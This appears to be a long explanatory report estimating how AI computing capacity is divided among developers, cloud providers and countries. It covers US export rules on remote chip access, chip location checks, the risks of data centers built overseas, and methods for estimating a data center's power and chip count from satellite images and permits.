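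Epoch AI had to estimate Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud. This half serves outside customers, but it also runs Gemini models for businesses, which Epoch AI counts as DeepMind's use. The other half supports DeepMind's research, Gemini's consumer products, and Google's other products.

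- Chips Google owned: 4.98 million H100e
- Chips installed and running, at 69%: 3.42 million H100e
- DeepMind's share: 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%
- DeepMind's compute: 3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The 35% and 57% are educated guesses, and Epoch AI thinks the combined share could be from about a third to two thirds. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, which includes its recommendation systems. Epoch AI also assumes that Meta's AI lab used about half of Meta's running chips, with a range of 33 to 80%.

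Given these uncertainties, DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, but the five developers almost certainly used only part of the world's chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. The total in operation was about 16 million H100e if chips took one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they took two. By the September figures, the three developers had about 3.5 million H100e, or 22 to 30% of the total. All five had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the larger total.

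Smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, and models for images, video and biology probably use much of the rest. The developers' share may grow quickly. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the stock and both rates continued, with their compute quadrupling each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Chip makers would then have to expand production much faster for the two companies to keep growing at that rate.

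### Why ownership does not show use

The largest developers rent from several providers, and a rental contract can move a whole site from one user to another without changing who owns it. In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceX's AI lab, agreed to rent all of the original Colossus data center and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX still owns the chips. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

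It is also harder to decide whose compute to count when a company's models run on another company's platform. Microsoft, for example, lets its cloud customers use OpenAI's models on chips that Microsoft controls. Epoch AI left this compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for it and couldn't switch it to research. Including it could raise the total by up to about 25%. Amazon and Google also run Anthropic's models for their customers, but Epoch AI included that compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it and books all the revenue. It made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

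### AI compute and the cloud market

Cloud market figures measure what customers pay for computing services of all kinds, including ordinary storage, databases and websites. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of this market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group data in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy's figures for smaller providers include 4% for Oracle, 3% for SpaceX and 2% each for CoreWeave and Anthropic, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

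Companies rank differently by AI compute than by cloud market share. Google is third in the cloud market but owns the most AI compute. Meta has about 10% of the world's AI compute and no cloud business. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100 equivalents were about 4% of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025, twice its current share of the cloud market.

The cloud market has also become slightly less concentrated over the past year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). By the third quarter of 2026, their share was back at 61%. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reports that neoclouds had 5% of the market in early 2026 and a much larger share of its AI segments.

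Estimates of AI's share of the cloud market depend on the definition used. Synergy counts about a third of the market as AI-specific, around $56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Gartner (2026), another research firm, forecast only $42 billion of spending on "AI-optimized" cloud infrastructure for the whole year. Gartner's figure covers rented infrastructure, while Synergy's market also includes platforms for building and running software.

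### Competition inquiries

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) completed an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the UK market and that customers very rarely switched providers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). Services differ technically between providers, and providers charge "egress fees" when customers move data out. The CMA also objected to the high prices Microsoft charges AWS and Google for Microsoft software that their customers want to use.

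In its provisional findings, the CMA calculated that UK customers, who spent £9 billion on cloud services in 2023, would pay about £430 million more a year if weak competition kept prices 5% above the competitive level, as Engadget's *UK seeks greater regulatory power over Microsoft and Amazon Web Services* reports.

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on their conduct. On March 31, 2026, the CMA decided not to open cloud investigations into whether they should have that status. It accepted voluntary commitments from both companies to reduce egress fees and make their services work better with other services, and its board planned to review progress after six months. The law firm Steptoe called the decision pragmatic in *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*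 (2026). In *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*, Kirkwood (2026) reports a debate over whether the CMA is doing enough in a sector that AI increasingly depends on.

The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software and, in October 2026, proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status in that area (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). It published the outcome of its consultation on December 2. The case covers AI assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot (Ingham, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, 2026), but it does not directly concern the rental of AI chips.

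The European Commission opened three inquiries into cloud services in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large digital platforms. Two examine whether AWS and Microsoft's Azure should count as "gatekeepers" even though neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. Gatekeepers must follow a set of rules on fair competition. The third inquiry examines whether the law's rules suit cloud services. The Commission aimed to complete the two company inquiries in about a year.

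### Dependence and economies of scale

Critics of this concentration worry that AI developers depend on companies that compete with them. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also sells Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's models. When chips are scarce, a provider in this position has to choose whether to supply its own lab or its customer.

Some providers also invest in the developers. Amazon said in November 2024 that it had raised its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion, and Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI. A provider that invests in a developer benefits when the developer succeeds, so it has a reason to supply chips. But the investment can tie the developer more closely to one provider, and part of the money may return to the investor as payment for cloud services.

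However, large data centers are so expensive that a market with many equal providers may be impossible. The CMA acknowledged in its provisional findings that there may be "a natural limit" to the number of effective competitors. Having few providers also makes rules on compute easier to enforce.

Frontier developers are less locked in than the customers the CMA described. OpenAI has added Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon to its original provider, Microsoft. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceX, and is buying its own chips. For these developers, a shortage of chips may be a bigger problem than the cost of switching. Google's contract with SpaceX works out at about $4.50 per H100e per hour, roughly three times the price of long-term rentals in August 2025. SpaceX only began selling cloud services in 2026, so high prices are not limited to established cloud companies.

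The growth of newer providers does not always make developers less dependent on the old ones. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and 45% in the first quarter of 2026, so a hyperscaler has controlled part of CoreWeave's capacity. Nvidia supports neoclouds, partly by investing in them directly, to keep a few large buyers from dominating its market. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

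## Which countries host the chips, and who uses them from abroad

Roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States and about a tenth is in China. Both shares are estimates, and the data is weakest on China. A chip's location also does not show who uses it, because customers can rent it over the internet from another country.

### Shares by country

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and China had 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, long strong in traditional supercomputing, had only small shares. Pilz and colleagues believed this distribution was broadly representative, even though their dataset missed most of the world's capacity. That claim is hardest to defend for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also used Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out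 of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

According to a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate combines customs records with figures for chips that countries make themselves. Customs records can capture imported chips even if nobody has found the data center they went to.

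Customs records also have gaps, because chips can move to another country after they arrive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Billing addresses are an even poorer guide, because they don't show where the servers went. After US export controls took effect, the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to customers in Singapore rose from 8% to 22%, according to a JPMorgan report described in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

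The estimates also differ in what they count.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Known AI supercomputers, by location | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, by country where they ended up | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips sold, by nationality of owner | more than 71% | just over 5% |

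The US figure in the last row is a minimum, since it includes only the five hyperscalers. Smuggling could explain most of the difference between China's 5% and 10% figures, because the 5% ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million H100e, or 10% of a world stock of 20 million. Without the smuggled chips, China would have about 6 or 7%.

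Epoch AI's list of individual data centers is unsuitable for calculating national shares. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of the list, shows three Chinese sites among the 86 that Epoch AI covered in September 2026. A later edition with 96 sites includes 14 in Texas alone. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so its size requirement doesn't explain the imbalance. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023. Most of them probably do ordinary computing, but the three listed are clearly a small sample of what China has.

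The US government may not have a much better public count of China's computing capacity. In August 2026 two senators proposed the China AI Power Report Act, which would require an annual official assessment of China's chips, data centers and computing capacity, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

### Territory, provider and chips

Compute sovereignty is the degree to which a country controls the compute it depends on. Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish between where a data center is, the nationality of the company that provides the compute, and where the chips come from. A country can host a large data center and still depend on foreign companies to provide the compute and supply the chips.

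The government of the country that hosts a data center can inspect it or cut off its power. The provider's home government can give orders to the company, and the government of the country that supplies the chips can attach conditions to their sale. In Abilene, Texas, the United States fills all three roles. At many sites elsewhere, the roles are split between several countries, and the customer can come from yet another.

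### Horinger: Chinese territory, Chinese owner, Chinese chips

The Chinese company Huawei owns the chips at a large campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI bases this on satellite images, company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips.

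Construction of the campus began in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025. Two more opened in May and August 2026. Epoch AI expects another in late December, which would bring the campus to 104,000 H100e, and one in early 2028, which would bring it to 141,000. For the last figure, Epoch AI assumes that the building has room for 100,000 of Huawei's next chips and that about 76% of the space is filled, the reported rate for data centers in the area. One report mentions an eventual 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed this.

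In early November, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's later figure of 1,475,000 H100e for Colossus 2 lowers that to about 5.5%. Horinger also gets much less compute per megawatt, about 480 H100e compared with about 1,240 in Abilene.

Huawei can't easily make up the difference by installing more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor in an AI chip. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028. The software for Chinese chips is also less reliable and poorly documented. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese developers will therefore probably keep training on Western chips when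 they can get them, for at least the next few years.

Some of those chips are in China legally. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei has about 213,000 Nvidia H20s, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data published by Globaia. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. It performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the site comes to about 32,000 H100e. The data labels Alibaba's ownership of the site as "confident" and its use of the chips as "likely".

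### Nusajaya: an operator with a name and a user without one

The Nusajaya campus in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has about seven times as much compute as Horinger. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus has 584,000 H100e of compute, from Nvidia H100 and B300 chips, and 473 megawatts of IT power. In an earlier edition of Epoch AI's list, the campus was the fifth-largest AI data center in the world by power.

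The estimate for about half of this compute depends on an assumption about construction times. In April 2026, four of the ten buildings looked mostly complete but still had construction work at the edges. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish the four buildings and three more for them to reach full capacity, and has counted them as operational since October 2. Its latest high-resolution satellite image is from March. The safer figure is 282,000 H100e, the capacity of the buildings that were already running in January.

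The operator is DayOne, which describes itself as headquartered in Singapore (DayOne) but has Chinese origins. It was spun out of the data center company GDS in 2025, according to Data Center Map's *DayOne Gerbang Nusajaya*, and Fortune (2025) describes GDS as Chinese. The Nusajaya campus used to carry the GDS name (entry in Baxtel's *DayOne to Acquire 65-Acre Johor Land Parcel from Malaysia’s Paragon Globe*, 2026).

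Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown. According to the investment research site Sacra, DayOne's revenue depends on how much computing equipment its customers install in its buildings, so the chips probably belong to one or more of those customers rather than to DayOne. The owners could be hyperscalers, neoclouds or the companies that run jobs on the chips.

Epoch AI names no user either. DayOne's Chinese origins are weak evidence of who the user is, because an operator can lease its building to anyone. Nusajaya is on Malaysian territory, a Singaporean company runs it and its chips are American, but these three parts of compute sovereignty do not on their own show whose models run there.

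Johor attracted data centers partly because AI made distance less important. Before ChatGPT, many data center services, such as online games, stock trading and video, worked much better close to their users, as Fortune explains. A company can train a model far from its users, which also makes it practical to train in a country where it can get chips it can't buy at home.

### Renting a chip that a company may not import

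US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to companies based in China, but for several years those companies appeared to be free to rent the same chips in other countries. The customer sends its code and data over the internet and receives the results the same way, so no hardware enters China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service and not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that advice as widely cited. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether this included chips that such a company would only rent. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia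 and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centers in these countries were built to supply compute to China, although some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China.

There is little public evidence about individual Chinese users. The US government has alleged that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, used Nvidia chips in data centers in East Asia, and the company reportedly also sought access through data centers in Europe, according to NDTV Profit. The allegation doesn't establish how many chips the company used or what it used them for.

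In 2026 Nvidia indicated that it would not sell chips to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report described in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. This is indirect evidence that renting GPUs to Chinese companies is common, since Nvidia would have little reason to set such a limit if hardly any customers came near it.

### The rule of November 2026

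The United States changed its rules on November 19, 2026, with an interim final rule that took effect immediately but is still open to public comment. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries.

An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same rule applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Access through an intermediary also counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

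The rule sets the limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

- TPP of one H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- Number of H100s at the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

This agrees with TechCrunch's calculation of about 750 H100s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is low, at about 0.13% of the estimated compute at Nusajaya. A customer just below the limit could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, assuming 40% utilization and 8-bit numbers. That is about ten times the compute used for Covenant-72B but only 1% of the estimate for Grok 4.

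A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many data centers. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, so splitting one training run across them wouldn't help. Separate jobs at unconnected sites are harder to count under this definition, even if the same company runs all of them.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data center abroad begins using them to supply a restricted customer above the limit, the owner or operator needs permission. Operators that already had such customers on November 19 have until February 17, 2027 (90 days) to get a license. Exporters are expected to keep records of how data centers check their customers.

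An exception covers commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Applying it requires knowing both who the customer is and what their computing jobs do.

BIS also requires a separate license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients and users headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American hyperscaler can therefore expand in Johor more easily than a Malaysian or Chinese company. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use to the government, according to The Vanguard USA.

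### Does the government have the authority?

BIS claims that rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since the 2023 rule. If so, many companies in China and Southeast Asia broke US rules while believing they were following the law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* is openly skeptical of the claim, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice about cloud services.

BIS's past support for the Remote Access Security Act is another difficulty, according to WilmerHale, because it suggests BIS thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The bill would add remote access to the activities the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers foreign access to controlled items over a network, including negligent access, when this poses a serious national security risk, according to a summary by the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

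The House of Representatives passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version in December 2025, arguing that the 2018 law doesn't explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). As of mid-November 2026, the Senate had not passed the House bill, according to Mint. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

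The new rule does much of what the bill was meant to authorize, but its legal basis is weaker without the bill. A data center company that challenged the rule in court could cite BIS's old advice and its support for the bill as evidence that the 2018 law doesn't authorize the rule.

The Cloud Security Act, a weaker proposal introduced in the House in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs customer checks or something similar to learn how Chinese companies use compute, even if it doesn't intend to stop them.

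### Checking where a chip is

A chip's approximate location can be checked by measuring how quickly it replies to a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far away it can be, because light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber:

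maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

If a chip's reply reaches a server within a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

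Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment adds time, so a chip in Johor might take several milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, though probably not enough to identify a building. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also reply from a different location.

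In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data center operators monitor their GPUs, including their location. Reuters reported that the software would estimate location from the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. It can help an honest operator show that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler can choose not to install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported.

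Even a perfect location check would not show who is renting a chip or what they are using it for. A chip in Johor gives the same reply whether it is rented to a company in Beijing or one in California, and the timing is the same whether the chip is training a model or running a chatbot. Location checks address smuggling, but they don't help enforce the new rule on remote access, which depends on who the customer is.

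### Should frontier sites be built overseas?

Besides keeping foreign companies away from American chips, the United States has to decide how much of its own frontier compute it wants abroad. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centers there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) sets out the main security questions these projects raise. The paper begins a nine-month research project supported by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Google has a commercial interest in where data centers can be built.

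The main argument for building data centers abroad is that building them in the US is difficult. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, key equipment and skilled workers are scarce, and some counties have stopped approving new data centers. Some governments elsewhere offer plenty of energy, faster permits and subsidies. Gulf states also have sovereign wealth funds that can pay for construction. Running inference closer to foreign users also makes replies faster.

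These advantages are less certain for frontier training. Brookings notes that the United States is already among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to a new site, and that American developers are building their own power plants next to data centers faster than developers in most other large economies. Epoch AI expected that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment from the Gulf, though it would probably not derail the growth of AI compute.

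On March 1, 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The attacks interrupted the power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the facility in Bahrain because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Operators can reinforce buildings or install air defenses, but these measures are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. A data center depends on transformers, generators and cooling equipment, and losing any of these can shut down a large cluster.

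A frontier site also contains things worth stealing, especially the parameters of unreleased models. Spies and dishonest employees are a threat in the United States too, but a foreign host government may also have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates. Brookings points out that even close allies' laws and intelligence interests differ from those of the United States.

Dependence on foreign sites would take longer to become a problem. If American developers came to rely on sites in another country, its government could use them as leverage in a dispute, and moving the capacity elsewhere would be expensive and take years. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on chip factories in Taiwan, but acknowledges that AI data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated. With 72% of AI compute in the United States, American developers are not yet close to that kind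 of dependence, though a single developer could reach it sooner by placing its largest training cluster abroad.

The United States also has leverage, because data centers in host countries need new chips every few years and it can refuse to license their export. This gives it some protection against a host that breaks an agreement, as long as no other country can supply comparable chips. This leverage doesn't help once someone has copied a model's parameters or destroyed a data center.

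Brookings asks which kinds of work could be done in which countries, and under what conditions, rather than rejecting overseas sites in general. One option would be to allow inference on released models in places where training a new frontier model would be too risky. This would reduce the harm from theft or an attack, because the most valuable unreleased models would stay in the United States. But the same chips can do both kinds of work, so the United States would need a way to confirm that a site approved for inference wasn't also used for training.

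## How outsiders find a data center, and how large a site could stay hidden

The largest AI data centers are seldom hard to find, because they take up a lot of land, need permits, and produce so much heat that most have rows of cooling equipment outdoors. Outsiders can also use these features to estimate a site's power, usually to within a factor of 1.4. Estimating the number of chips takes more guesswork. A site that uses less than about 10 megawatts can look like an ordinary commercial building.

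### Finding the building

Epoch AI begins its search for data centers with leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Its researchers first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They read that some were in Madison County, searched satellite images of the county, and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there resembled an Amazon data center they had already studied in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

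If the researchers can't pinpoint a site from the images, they use AI tools to search for documents, and a permit often gives a more precise address.

From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features:

- Cooling equipment: rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building
- Backup generators: a row of rectangular units along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks
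- A substation: in the United States, usually a gray slab with boxes and cables on it, and in China often a building with cables coming out

A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters wide, can show when a builder clears the land or finishes a roof. Epoch AI needs pixels of 30 centimeters or less to count fans, and recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Epoch AI sometimes also uses video and thermal images from drones, which help show whether a building is running.

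Permits provide some of the information that images can't. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site, in which case the generators' total capacity is a good guide to the site's peak power. Sometimes they install much less capacity, increasingly at the largest sites. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

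### Comparing images with announcements

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On October 15, 2024, Khazna said it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day supports this. On April 21, 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that parts of the foundation were still missing, and what appears to be the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

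Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also changed. It first expected the site to be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the end of the first phase.

Images can also reveal permit breaches. The Federation of American Scientists reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines.

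In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The trained imagery analyst who wrote the study, and who had also worked on Epoch AI's list, considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. They are better for following construction, because little changes on the outside once a building is finished. Images taken during construction can even show what the roof will later cover, such as how many rows of racks the floor can hold.

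It is harder to tell when a finished building starts working, as the timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows. On March 24, 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. A month later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which is the power of two buildings, so Epoch AI waited until late May to count Buildings 3 and 4 as operational.

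Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 8 would open seven months later, in early November, because it thought Building 3 had taken seven months from that point. But Epoch AI's timeline now lists Building 3 as opening in late May, after eight months, which would move Building 8 to late November. Abilene may therefore have reached its full 824 megawatts somewhat later than Epoch AI's date of November 1.

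Thermal images from space could help with this problem, because a running data center gives off heat. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a satellite that takes thermal images with 3.5-meter pixels. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing such images on data centers.

### Estimating power from fans

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images give little information about a site's power consumption or the number and type of its chips. Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a building leaves as heat. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little other information about power.

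Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how their capacity depends on visible features, such as the number of fans, the width of the fans and the floor space of the unit. An analyst who has identified the type of equipment in an image can then estimate the capacity of each unit and apply this formula:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

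The overhead accounts for heat that the cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI estimates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies, unless it has better information about the site.

A building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, gave Epoch AI a chance to test the first part of this method. Satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which standard industry conversions turn into megawatts:

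- Cooling capacity in tons, the industry's unit: 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160
- Cooling capacity in megawatts: 48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT power of each building at 79 megawatts, far below the 210.5 megawatts of heat that the towers could remove. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling. An accurate estimate of cooling capacity therefore does not guarantee an accurate estimate of IT power.

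### How large the errors are

Epoch AI knows the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. At other sites, it compared the model's results with less direct reference values, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips. The results were 77% to 118% of those values.

That range probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly to fit the same reference data. A separate analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, estimated at 237 megawatts, this would mean a range of about 170 to 330 megawatts, and the true value would fall outside such a range for one site in five. In principle, a cooling unit's capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs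 it.

The estimates for Colossus were less precise. They ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300.

The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers outside one building for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. This mistake was easy to notice because the figure was unrealistically high for a building of that size, but a similar mistake that produced a believable figure could go unnoticed.

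Some buildings have no visible cooling equipment to count. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

Epoch AI compares several kinds of evidence where possible. Few sites offer as much evidence as Abilene, for which it has six sources on power, including the substations, the cooling equipment and the number of chips. The resulting estimates of each building's facility power range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy figure.

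### From power to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing a site's IT power by the power each chip requires, including its share of the other equipment:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers and adds another 14%. Together, the two overheads come to a factor of 1.74, based on the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72.

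For Abilene, with a B200 rated at 1.2 kilowatts, the calculation runs as follows:

- Power per chip with overheads: 1.2 kilowatts × 1.74 ≈ 2.09 kilowatts
- Number of chips: 824,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.09 kilowatts ≈ 395,000
- Compute: 395,000 × 2.54 H100e per chip ≈ 1.0 million H100e

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that Epoch AI's own figure of 1.019 million H100e is instead based on Crusoe's figure of 50,000 GPUs per building. Eight buildings would therefore hold 400,000 chips, about 1% more than the formula gives.

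Abilene is a favorable case for the formula because the type of chip is known and the overheads come from the specifications of the server system that Oracle installed there. Epoch AI also applies the factor of 1.74 to servers with Google's and Amazon's chips, for which it has less information.

At most sites, Epoch AI has to infer the type of chip as well. It looks at which chips the owner was receiving and assumes they take one quarter to go into operation. A Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for instance, would have B200s. The type of chip greatly affects how much compute a building adds. Epoch AI assigns each of the buildings in Omaha 79 megawatts of IT power, but the site's total compute rises by very different amounts as they open.

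| Building in Omaha | Opening | Compute added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 401,000 |

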